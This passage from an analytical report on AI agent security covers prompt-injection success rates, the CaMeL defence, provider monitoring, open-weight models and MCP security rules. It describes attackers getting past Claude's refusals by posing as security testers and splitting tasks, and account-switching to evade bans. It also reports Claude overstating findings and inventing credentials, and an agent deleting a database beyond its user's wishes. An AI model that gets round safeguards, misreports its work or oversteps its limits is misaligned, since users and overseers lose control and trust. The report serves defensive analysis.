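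OpenAI's numbers come from different tests, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded about 0.05% of the time when typed directly into the chat and 3.77% when hidden in outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and a rate measured in September is a poor guide to any of these newer models.

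A model's attack success rate in one setting is a poor guide to its rate in others. VentureBeat notes that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen. A company that publishes one overall figure can choose a flattering setting, which is a good reason for companies to break down their results as Anthropic does.

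The clearest omission from Anthropic's prompt injection results in the Fable 5.1 card is how often auto mode refuses legitimate browser tasks. For the earlier version in Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the kind of behaviour that destroyed PocketOS's database. Those rates come from programming, and there is little reason to expect the same ones on shopping sites.

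### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A success rate of 1% sounds reassuring, and Anthropic reached about that level with an improved version of Claude for Chrome in late 2025. In that test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. So at least one succeeds with probability

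1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

An attacker who can try 100 times will therefore probably get through, and Anthropic itself treated the 1% as a meaningful risk.

The calculation depends heavily on attempts being independent, and the tests show that they often aren't. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would include at least one success about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63% (the match with the previous calculation is a coincidence). For Opus 4.6 operating a screen, independent attempts would have a 79% chance of success within eight tries, but the attackers needed 200 to reach 78.6%.

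Fable 5.1's browser results have the same pattern. If attempts were independent, a 2.64% success rate with ten attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only ten. Some scenarios seem close to safe however often an attacker tries, while others fail repeatedly. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the risk from repeated attempts against a single user on a single page.

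The lack of independence between failures is more worrying for a provider with millions of users, because attackers can reuse a successful attack against everyone with the same model. The attack may also work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had beaten Opus 4.5 and ran them against the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. A 1% failure rate could therefore mean that one user in a hundred is harmed at some point, or that nothing happens for months and then a great many people lose money in an afternoon.

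Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both its screen on incoming text and its check on outgoing actions. If each layer missed one attack in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But an attacker can search for wording that defeats both at once. In the stronger coding test, screening cut the success rate per attempt from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. Screening therefore helps much more against an attacker with a handful of tries than against one with 200. Anthropic reasonably replies that real attackers seldom get 200 tries at a known target without being noticed.

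False alarms also become more likely as an agent takes more actions. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, a task of 100 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. A block doesn't always make the task fail, because the agent can sometimes find another way to finish it. But somebody who uses an agent all day may notice an error rate that looks negligible for one action.

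### Designs that keep instructions and data apart

Because attacks carry over between models, Dziemian and colleagues call for defences in the agent's architecture as well as its training. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL settles what the agent will do before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written.

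Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the builder's latest invoice to the accountant. CaMeL handles the request as follows.

1. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. The program finds the newest invoice from the builder, looks up the accountant's address and sends the invoice there.
2. A second model reads untrusted material, such as the text of the builder's email, whenever the program needs a fact from it. This model has no tools, so it can return information but can't act.
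3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and it checks this record against a set of rules before every tool call.

A sentence planted in the builder's email can't add a step, because the program already exists, but it could still corrupt the data. If the program had to take the accountant's address from the email, an attacker could supply a false one. The record in the third step guards against this by showing that the address came from an outsider. The software can then refuse to send the invoice or ask the user first. Hardy's compiler lacked this ability to track whose authority lay behind each action.

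Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence, which is a modest loss for a security guarantee. It also used nearly three times as much model text per task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, and it depends on how well the rules are written. A planted sentence can still produce a false summary, which the user may then act on. Strict rules also make the software ask the user about more exceptions, which brings back approval fatigue.

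For browser agents, the larger difficulty is writing the program in advance. When an agent looks up an address in a contacts list, the kind of answer is predictable. On an unfamiliar shopping site, the agent can't locate the buttons until it has seen the page, and by then it has read any instructions planted there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) addresses this by having a model write a complete plan beforehand, with branches for the different things the agent might find. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction. An attacker could also still mislead the agent about which branch to follow, for example with a fake button. The performance loss is much larger than CaMeL's on AgentDojo, and the security guarantee is weaker.

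Microsoft's FIDES, a related design, labels data by trust level and confidentiality, and applies fixed rules to actions that depend on that data. The agent can choose some of its steps as it works, but it is allowed fewer actions as it reads more from untrusted sources.

### Whether a model can be an enforcement point

Some security researchers would give the model no role in enforcement. Surapani and colleagues hold that the planning model "is not an inherently trusted decision-maker", and that every action it proposes needs an outside check on who authorised it and where the idea came from. Their argument is strong, because the model is the one component that has to read an attacker's instructions, and those instructions can persuade it not to refuse. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

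The reply is that fixed rules can't determine what the user wants. If someone tells an agent to "sort out my trip", the request may or may not cover cancelling a hotel, and no list of permitted addresses will settle the question. So far, only a language model or the user can interpret such a request at all well, and the user delegated the task to avoid that work.

This reply shows that a model has to take part in the decision, but not that the model reading the web page should make the final decision. CaMeL also relies on a model to interpret the user's request, but does so before any outside text is read. Auto mode in Claude Code separates the roles differently. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic deliberately withholds the outside text the agent has read. A planted instruction can therefore influence the agent but can't reach the classifier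 directly. Because the classifier can refuse an action before it takes effect, it is an enforcement point even though it is also a model.

The check still missed 17% of cases, and whether that is good enough depends on the action. A check that is nearly always right and understands the request is probably better for tidying an inbox than a rigid rule that users soon switch off. A fixed limit or a pause at the bank is worth the annoyance when the action is a large transfer.

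Providers have a commercial reason to pay for these checks, since few people will give an agent their passwords if they expect strangers to control it. But the incentive is strongest for the provider's own branded products. The 0% result applies to Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork with auto mode on. A company that puts the same model in its own browser without equivalent screening starts closer to the 2.64% result, and its customers may have no way of knowing that the protection is weaker.

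## Provider account monitoring and the gap left by open-weight models

Better training and screening protect users from strangers who plant instructions, but they are less useful when the user is the attacker. Auto mode's classifier judges an agent's actions partly by what the user asked for, and a criminal's agent may be doing exactly what the criminal asked. Model providers therefore also monitor accounts for signs of abuse and ban the customers responsible. A ban prevents further abuse from that account, but the actions that revealed the abuse have usually taken effect by then.

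### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group it believes to be Chinese state-sponsored was using the agent to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities, and published the report on 13 November.

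Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got around this by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm and by splitting the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. A real security firm testing a client's defences gives its agents many of the same tasks, so checks on individual tool calls can hardly distinguish the two. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, which no single request could have shown.

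The targets were worse placed to see the pattern because each could examine the traffic reaching its own network, but not the instructions behind it or the attempts on the other organisations. A security company with several of the targets as clients might have noticed similarities, but it would not have seen the instructions either. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not anything it did with other companies' models.

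Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own records). He added that existing tools could already do what Anthropic described, and that outsiders had little to check. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". China's foreign ministry said that the country does not support hacking.

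Much of the scepticism concerned Anthropic's estimate that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work by itself. Anthropic's own disclosures gave the sceptics some support. It reported that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials. It also had to correct its public summary a day after publication, because it had written thousands of requests per second when it meant thousands of requests, often several per second.

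These objections weaken the claim that this was a new kind of attack more than they weaken the case for monitoring. Even a campaign that used only familiar techniques would be easier to recognise for someone who could see all 30 targets. But outsiders can't confirm the number of targets or how quickly Anthropic reacted, because Anthropic holds the records. It also benefits from appearing vigilant.

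### From an automated flag to a ban

Model providers first use classifiers to flag possible violations, since no team could read everything customers send. Human investigators then examine the flagged accounts and look for others that belong to the same operation. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking, and says it found them this way. The number of bans doesn't show how many attackers went undetected or how many honest security testers were banned by mistake.

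The last step is to warn the victims. A provider can stop its model from helping an intruder, but it can't remove the intruder from a victim's network or change stolen passwords. If the warning arrives late or nobody acts on it, banning the account may only force the attackers to continue with other tools.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them shows the value of looking across conversations better than any of the hacking cases. A company ran a set of dating apps in which users saw about three AI personas for every real person. Claude played the personas and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Within any one conversation, the app's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing companion, and nothing revealed the deception or how the company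 made money. Anthropic banned the accounts, alerted the other AI companies whose models had done smaller jobs for the apps, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had evaded their reviews.

The 2026 report also partly addresses Beaumont's complaint by listing, for several cases, internet domains and network addresses that other defenders can look for. In July, Microsoft had separately described one of the methods used in a Russian espionage campaign that the report covers. Outsiders can therefore check more than they could in 2025, but they still rely on Anthropic's account of what the attackers asked Claude to do.

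### How customers escape monitoring

A provider can detect an operation and ban its accounts without stopping it, because the operators can switch to other accounts. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second group. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from this campaign between May and July 2026.

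Other attackers pose as real customers. One politically motivated hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the access tokens that developers' programs use to reach a model. The hacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. If a provider blocks a stolen key, it also cuts off the business that owns it, at least until the business gets a new one.

Customers can also move to a provider with weaker safeguards. Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to a model from another American company and to Claude Opus 4.6. A provider that keeps older models on sale can therefore give customers a way around the safeguards on its newer ones. Providers share findings with each other, but usually after an operation has been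 running for some time.

Some use is harder for the provider to examine. If a customer's contract requires the provider to delete prompts and answers immediately, classifiers can still check the text as it passes, but investigators cannot reread it if they become suspicious later. When a company buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, its account is with Amazon. Anthropic may lack the payment details and network addresses that would link the account to others, and would probably need Amazon's help to close it. Amazon could monitor the account itself, but it would miss whatever the same customer did elsewhere.

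Customers have good reasons to want less monitoring, as Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, show. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training. Anthropic also disclosed what some of those customers had sent. One, who Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Another was an engineer whose requests contained internal code and working credentials from several large companies. Neither could have known that the material had gone to Anthropic, where investigators could read it. Hospitals and law firms that use Claude for legitimate work send it equally sensitive material.

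Providers have commercial reasons both to monitor accounts and to limit that monitoring. Distillation helps competitors, and accounts opened with stolen cards use computing power that nobody pays for, so a provider gains from catching both. Anthropic lists distillation as a harm alongside biological misuse and surveillance, which suggests that the same monitoring protects its sales as well as the public. But investigators cost money, mistaken bans lose paying customers, and a business that values confidentiality may prefer a provider that monitors less closely. Monitoring is therefore likely to be most thorough where abuse harms the provider itself, and an attack on a third party's network may do it little harm beyond bad publicity.

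### Safeguards that stay in one product

Auto mode protects only the products that include it, and the same is true of some of Anthropic's election safeguards. *An update on our election safeguards*, published in April 2026, describes several safeguards. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints evenly. On Claude.ai, its chat website, it also adds written instructions on neutrality to every conversation and displays a banner that sends people with questions about voting to a nonpartisan guide. A developer who builds another product on Claude gets the training but has to supply the instructions and the banner.

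This difference became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. For Claude, the figure was one in three. Anthropic told NPR in November that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers replied that they got similar results on the web interface.

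If the testers are right, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's poor result, and the safeguards on the website did not work very well. But in giving its explanation, Anthropic also admitted that people can use Claude without some of the protections it advertises. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports a similar explanation from earlier, during the 2024 campaign, when an Anthropic executive said that its election safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first and that the company hoped to improve the developer interface later.

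### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the downloaded copy

An open-weight model can be run without any monitoring by its provider. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made its weights public on 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

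The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, so it was still a much better hacking tool than the one Moonshot had released in July. In Moonshot's tests, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, completed 85.7% of the tasks, compared with 81% for Moonshot's released model. By these figures Moonshot met its goal, since a stronger open model already existed. However, an attacker who wants more capability than Moonshot's model offers can download DeepSeek's instead.

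Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* at the launch that nobody outside Moonshot could check the numbers until the weights came out. Now anyone with enough computing power can check them. This is an advantage of open models, since outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign in the same way.

Leaving material out of a model's training data changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so every downloaded copy has the change, even on a computer with no internet connection. Monitoring, however, depends on classifiers and investigators who receive the model's traffic. A copy on somebody else's machine sends them nothing, and there is no account to ban. Moonshot can monitor people who use Kimi through its own apps, but anyone it bans can still download the model.

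Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but Kimi K3 shows how little that may achieve. The British and American government institutes that test AI models examined it in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Its lack of skill was a better protection than its safeguards. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, which the institutes tested with safeguards disabled. K3.1 Pro's much higher score on Moonshot's test suggests that this protection has weakened.

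A new owner can also retrain the model. Before Kimi K3's weights were released, Forkast (2026) warned that users could remove its remaining safeguards and run it beyond any central oversight. Restoring missing knowledge is probably harder than removing a refusal, because the owner has to find suitable material and pay for the training. That is a good argument for Moonshot's method, but the method also hinders defenders, who need the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic cites this need to justify releasing models that attackers can misuse.

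Some users of open-weight models can still be monitored. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many people will rent access from a hosting company. The host receives their requests and could monitor them much as Anthropic does. But a customer can choose a host that doesn't monitor requests, and a state-sponsored group like the one Anthropic described in 2025 could presumably afford its own machines.

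An honest company that runs an open-weight model itself has to do what the provider would otherwise have done, including screening for planted instructions and recording what its agents did. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would still protect it. When the user is hostile, the remaining checks are mostly in the systems under attack, whose owners never agreed to deal with the agent and may not know one is involved. Rules in a tool protocol would add little, because an attacker who controls both ends of a connection can ignore them. The group in the 2025 campaign, for example, connected Claude to its hacking tools through MCP servers it had set up for the purpose.

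## The Model Context Protocol's security rules and the dispute over who must enforce them

Attackers who build their own MCP servers can ignore the protocol's rules. But most deployers are honest, and for them MCP looks like a good place for a shared control because so many applications and services already use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts over 950 servers in Claude's directory and millions of people using them every day. The announcement of the July 2026 revision by Model Context Protocol (2026) puts downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the official libraries for building MCP programs, at close to half a billion a month. Downloads are a weaker sign of MCP's reach and a poor measure of its number of users, because automated tests download the same library again and again.

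### How an agent finds and calls a tool

In MCP, the host is the agent application, such as Cursor. The host runs a separate client for each server it connects to. A server may run on the user's machine, where the client starts it like any other program, or on another company's computers, where the client reaches it over the web.

Before an agent can call a tool, the client asks the server for its tool list. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the entry for a weather forecast tool has a name (get_weather), a description in ordinary language and the format of the inputs (here, a location). The host gives the list to the model along with the user's request. If the model proposes calling get_weather for New York, the client sends the call to the server, which returns the forecast as text, as in the calendar assistant example.

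Text from the server reaches the model twice, in the tool list and in the result of a tool call. A malicious server can therefore plant instructions in a tool's description before the agent has called any tool.

Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host should keep the conversation and give each server only the context it needs. A server should not be able to see what the agent does with other servers. Servers should also be extremely easy to build, with hosts doing the complicated work. This principle surely helped MCP spread, and it helps explain why so many of the protocol's protections are optional for people who write servers.

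### The rules added since 2024

MCP launched in November 2024 with no authorisation rules. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) lists what each later revision added. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth, and the June 2025 revision tied each access token to one server. The November 2025 revision added a new way for clients to identify themselves, and the July 2026 revision added a check on who issued a token.

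Suppose a user connects an agent to a calendar server that uses OAuth. The server refuses the client's first request and points it to an authorisation server, which issues tokens for the calendar. The client opens a page in the user's browser, where the user logs in and approves the connection. The authorisation server then sends back a one-time code, and the client exchanges the code for a token, which it attaches to every later request.

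When the client requests the token, it must name the server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. Otherwise, a malicious weather server could try the client's token on the user's calendar server, which might accept it. A server also must not forward the client's token to a service behind it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that this service may rely on knowing who is calling, for example to limit each caller's request rate. Its logs could also attribute the request to the wrong party, which would hinder any later investigation.

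The issuer check guards against a different attack, known as a mix-up. One client may use many authorisation servers, some of them run by strangers. A malicious server gets the client to send it a code that an honest server issued, and the attacker then exchanges the code for a token. Since July, clients must compare the issuer named in a reply with the one they expected. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that OAuth's users have known about such problems for years, and that the problems matter more in MCP because a single client connects to so many organisations.

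The check has a gap because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends that authorisation servers identify themselves in their replies. If a server neither does so nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds anyway. The maintainers expect to require servers to identify themselves in a later revision.

A client can also start with a narrow token and request wider access later. When an agent attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should list the missing scope in its refusal, and the client can ask the user to approve a wider token. This could not have protected PocketOS's database, because Railway had no separate permission for deleting disks. Permissions can also accumulate over a long task, because the client requests each new scope together with all the scopes it had requested before. An agent that needed to delete one file in the morning may still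 be able to delete files in the afternoon.

The best-known change in July was the removal of sessions. Previously, a client opened a session with an introductory exchange and included the session's number in every later request. This tied the client to the particular server computer that had issued the number, which made large services awkward to run. Each request now contains everything needed to process it. Removing sessions also means that attackers can no longer steal a session number and use it to impersonate someone on a server that checks nothing else.

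Servers that need to keep information between calls now return a handle, such as an identifier for a shopping basket, which the model repeats in later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that handles are easy to steal because they sit in the conversation, where planted text can expose them. The title overstates the danger, because the official guidance treats a handle as a name and not as a capability in Hardy's sense, so the server should check the caller's permission every time. If it does, a stranger can't use a stolen handle. On a server with no authentication, however, anyone who has the handle can use the basket.

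Kale also thinks the July revision moved enforcement from the protocol to developers. But the official guidance already forbade servers from using sessions for authentication, so developers had this responsibility before the revision, which mostly made it harder to overlook.

### What the specification requires, recommends and cannot enforce

MCP's specification follows an internet standards convention that uses capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. Supporting authorisation is optional, so the strict rules about tokens apply only to developers who choose to support it.

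| Measure | Status | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Using OAuth | Optional | Server and client |
| Rejecting tokens issued for another server | Required with OAuth | Server |
| Checking the issuer if the reply names one | Required with OAuth | Client |
| Naming the issuer in the reply | Recommended | Authorisation server |
| Validating inputs, controlling access and limiting the rate of calls | Required | Server |
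| Distrusting labels from untrusted servers | Required | Client |
| Letting a person refuse tool calls | Recommended | Host |
| Showing the exact command before a one-click local installation | Required | Client |

Some of the requirements are vague. For instance, every server must have "proper access controls", but the developer of a server with no authentication can decide that it needs none.

The Model Context Protocol project's July 2026 draft of its specification overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". However, this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives such words formal force only when they are written in capitals. The page on tools only recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls. The draft overview also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

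The concession is correct, and it would be for any protocol. A server can reject a badly formed message or a token meant for a different server, because it can detect those faults in what it receives. It can't check whether the host asked the user to confirm a tool call, because the request is the same either way.

The Model Context Protocol specification contains binding security requirements, as the table shows, although *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) claims it has none. It is still fair to ask who checks compliance with them. The protocol's project runs automated tests to score its official SDKs, and a proposed change to the standard now needs a matching test before it can become final. These tests cover the SDKs, so a developer can still build an unsafe server with an SDK that passes all of them.

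Nobody appears to have published a good count of how many working servers follow the rules. Kale cites a scan by Censys, a company that surveys the internet, which found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April 2026. The scan measured only whether services were exposed. Some may have required a valid token from every caller, and the count leaves out servers on laptops and private networks.

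Toolradar's *MCP Server Security* reports that a group called AgentSeal scanned 1,808 servers and found at least one security problem in 66% of them. The most common kind was command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command. Toolradar does not explain how AgentSeal picked the servers or what it counted as a problem, so the percentage may not apply to servers in general. The percentage also does not measure compliance with the OAuth rules, because a server can obey all of them and still have an injection bug.

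Progress is likely to be slow. Dhamsania warns that servers built in MCP's first year probably rest on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. Under a new policy, the maintainers wait at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it, which gives developers time to adapt but little reason to hurry.

### Why a server's own label proves little

Since March 2025, servers have been able to give their tools four yes-or-no labels: whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. A client should assume the worst about a tool with no labels. Clients usually use the labels to decide whether to ask the user for approval, so a client might run a read-only tool immediately but ask before running a destructive one.

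A server's author writes the labels for its tools, so a tool marked as read-only can still delete files, and a client cannot inspect code on someone else's computer. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when the labels were first proposed, asking how a client could use a flag it knew it couldn't trust, according to a March 2026 post on labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026). As a compromise, the protocol calls every label a hint and requires clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server.

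Clients therefore have to decide which servers to trust, and most trust any server the user has installed. But users sometimes install malicious ones. mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* describes postmark-mcp, a package with a hidden backdoor, as the first confirmed malicious MCP package. A server may also behave well when installed and change later. Dhamsania mentions registries that keep a copy of each tool's definition and raise an alarm if it changes. This detects a changed description, but not a change in behaviour that leaves the description the same.

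If an untrusted server falsely labels a tool as harmless, a client that believes the label skips the prompt that might have stopped the damage. Believing a false "destructive" label only wastes a moment of the user's time. Clients could therefore safely use untrusted labels to add caution, but this would help little because they should already assume the worst about unlabelled tools.

Even an accurate label describes only one tool, and the danger can come from combining several. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta" for an agent. Researchers demonstrated the danger with a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The calendar tool could accurately have been labeled read-only, because it only had to read out the attacker's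 event.

GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, which would help a host detect when all three conditions are present. The host could then require approval for outgoing messages once the agent has read a stranger's text. This is a sensible use of labels because the host makes the decision and can combine the labels with its own information. The approach would still depend on servers supplying accurate labels, and the maintainers advise developers to use network controls or a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, for anything that must be guaranteed.

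As of March 2026, hardly anyone was making full use of the existing labels. No client let users filter tools by label or displayed the labels in its approval prompts. GitHub's read-only mode is the closest thing in wide use, and about 17% of users turn it on. The maintainers attribute the weak demand partly to a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want many more labels than MCP has.

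### What gateways can do with the new headers

The July revision is more useful for the information it makes available to other checks. A deployer can route its agents' traffic through a gateway, a program that can apply one set of rules to every server. Until July, the tool's name was inside the body of each request, so a gateway had to unpack the whole body to find it. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, says that most companies therefore never wrote rules about tools and let the traffic through ungoverned.

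Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, a labelled line that comes before the body. A server's author can also mark particular inputs to be copied into headers. Körbächer gives the example of a security team that wants no more than ten database queries per customer per minute, and none in a certain European region from the company's test machines. A standard gateway can now apply that rule by reading the headers.

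An agent could get around this by naming a harmless tool in the headers and a dangerous one in the body, so a server must reject a request in which the two disagree. But the rule doesn't apply to clients that use an older version of MCP, so they can fool a gateway that trusts their headers. Körbächer advises refusing requests that use older versions or sending them to a gateway that reads the body.

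The headers don't always show what a request will do. In the specification's database example, the server marks only the region for copying, so the client puts the region in a header and leaves the query in the body. The gateway can count queries and block those sent to a particular region, but it cannot distinguish a query that counts customers from one that deletes them.

A gateway can also check only the traffic that reaches it. The agent in the PocketOS accident contacted Railway from a command line, so no MCP gateway would have received the request. A gateway would also miss the actions of a local server that does all its work on the user's machine. A deployer can close the command-line route by blocking every connection from the agent's machine except those to the gateway, but the protection then depends at least as much on the network rule as on the gateway.

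Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both recommend putting identity checks, permissions and logging in a layer in front of the servers, instead of trusting each server separately. Microsoft's own design, *MCP Security Gateway*, requires every component to refuse a call if it hits an error, so that a crash doesn't let every call through. The recommendation seems right for a company with dozens of servers, many of them written by other people. But the deployer has to pay for the gateway and write its rules, and small deployers may do neither.

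The July release also supports a simpler control for large companies. An IT department can use its existing identity system to decide which agents may connect to which services, just as it grants access to staff. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, calls this a real improvement, because connecting an agent previously relied more on trust than on policy.

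### Questions in the middle of a call

A server can also stop partway through a call to send the user a question. For example, if an agent tells a file server to clear out a folder, the server can return a question instead of a result, such as the maintainers' example "Delete 3 files?". The client shows the question to the user, then sends the original call again with the answer attached. Since July, a server may send questions only while it is handling a call, so users should never get one unrelated to their agent's work.

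Earlier versions also supported such questions, but only over a connection that stayed open. Supabase, a database hosting company, runs its MCP server without sessions and had found the questions hard to support. Inian Parameshwaran, its head of product, said in July that its tools could now confirm with the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data.

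This divides the work better than most of the checks described so far. Supabase can work out what a query will delete, and the user knows whether they want the deletion. The host can display the question beside the conversation that led to it, whereas an email service that asks its account holder directly can't show that conversation.

Supabase can't tell who answered its questions. A host could accept every question automatically or let the model reply, and the answer would look the same to Supabase. MCP also allows a server to send the user to a web page, where the answer doesn't pass through the client. This is safer unless the agent also controls the browser. If many servers ask questions, users will develop approval fatigue here too, so Supabase would do well to limit its questions to deletions and costs.

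A server's operator must also decide what to do when a host can't show questions to the user. The operator can refuse the call and lose some customers' goodwill, or run the query without confirmation. MCP has a standard error for clients that lack a required feature, so a refusal is at least easy to explain.

### What a request leaves out

A server that receives a tool call gets the tool's name, the inputs, usually a token, and whatever name the client gives itself. It doesn't get the user's request, because of the principle that servers should not read the conversation. Most users probably wouldn't want to send their whole conversation to the author of a weather tool, but without the request, a server can't judge whether a call fits the task.

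An application could put a statement of purpose in the spare field that MCP requests have for extra information, but other companies' servers would not be set up to look for it there. Even if MCP standardised the statement, the model would probably have to write it, possibly after reading an attacker's text, so a server that relied on it would be little safer than before.

MCP also has no standard way to carry a user's limits through several handovers. Suppose a worker asks an agent to tidy a shared folder without deleting anything. The agent gives part of the job to a second agent, which calls an MCP server, which uses a storage company's service. Each token covers a single step. The ban on forwarding tokens is sound, but it means the server contacts the storage company with different credentials, which may well permit deletion. The instruction to delete nothing exists only in the first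 conversation, so it reaches the storage service only if every program along the way repeats it.

Syed describes how an attacker could exploit such a chain. A planted instruction makes one agent delegate a task to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's authority and then deals with an outside service under the first agent's name. Checks that cover only one protocol at a time miss this because each step looks legitimate.

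MCP does address one narrow case of the confused deputy problem, in servers that connect clients to another company's service. Such a server may use a single identity for all its clients. If a user has approved that identity once, the browser may remember the approval, and an attacker who registers a new client can exploit it without the user seeing a consent page. MCP therefore requires the server to ask for consent separately for each client. This protects the connection but does not preserve an instruction such as "delete nothing".

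MCP's other weak point is record-keeping. Duraphe complained in September 2026 that the protocol lacked built-in standards for tracing and logging, so a company might be unable to find out what an agent had done and who had authorised it. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the July revision standardised the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier. If every program passes the identifier on, a company can follow a call from the agent application through the MCP server to the services behind it.

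But nothing requires an outside server to pass on the identifier, which links requests without recording who approved them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also marks MCP's own logging feature as outdated and refers developers to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. This is sensible engineering, because companies already have tools that read OpenTelemetry. But the change doesn't specify which facts a server must record or how long to keep them, so a deployer who needs evidence after an accident will depend on what each server's operator happened to save.

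### OX Security and the commands that start local servers

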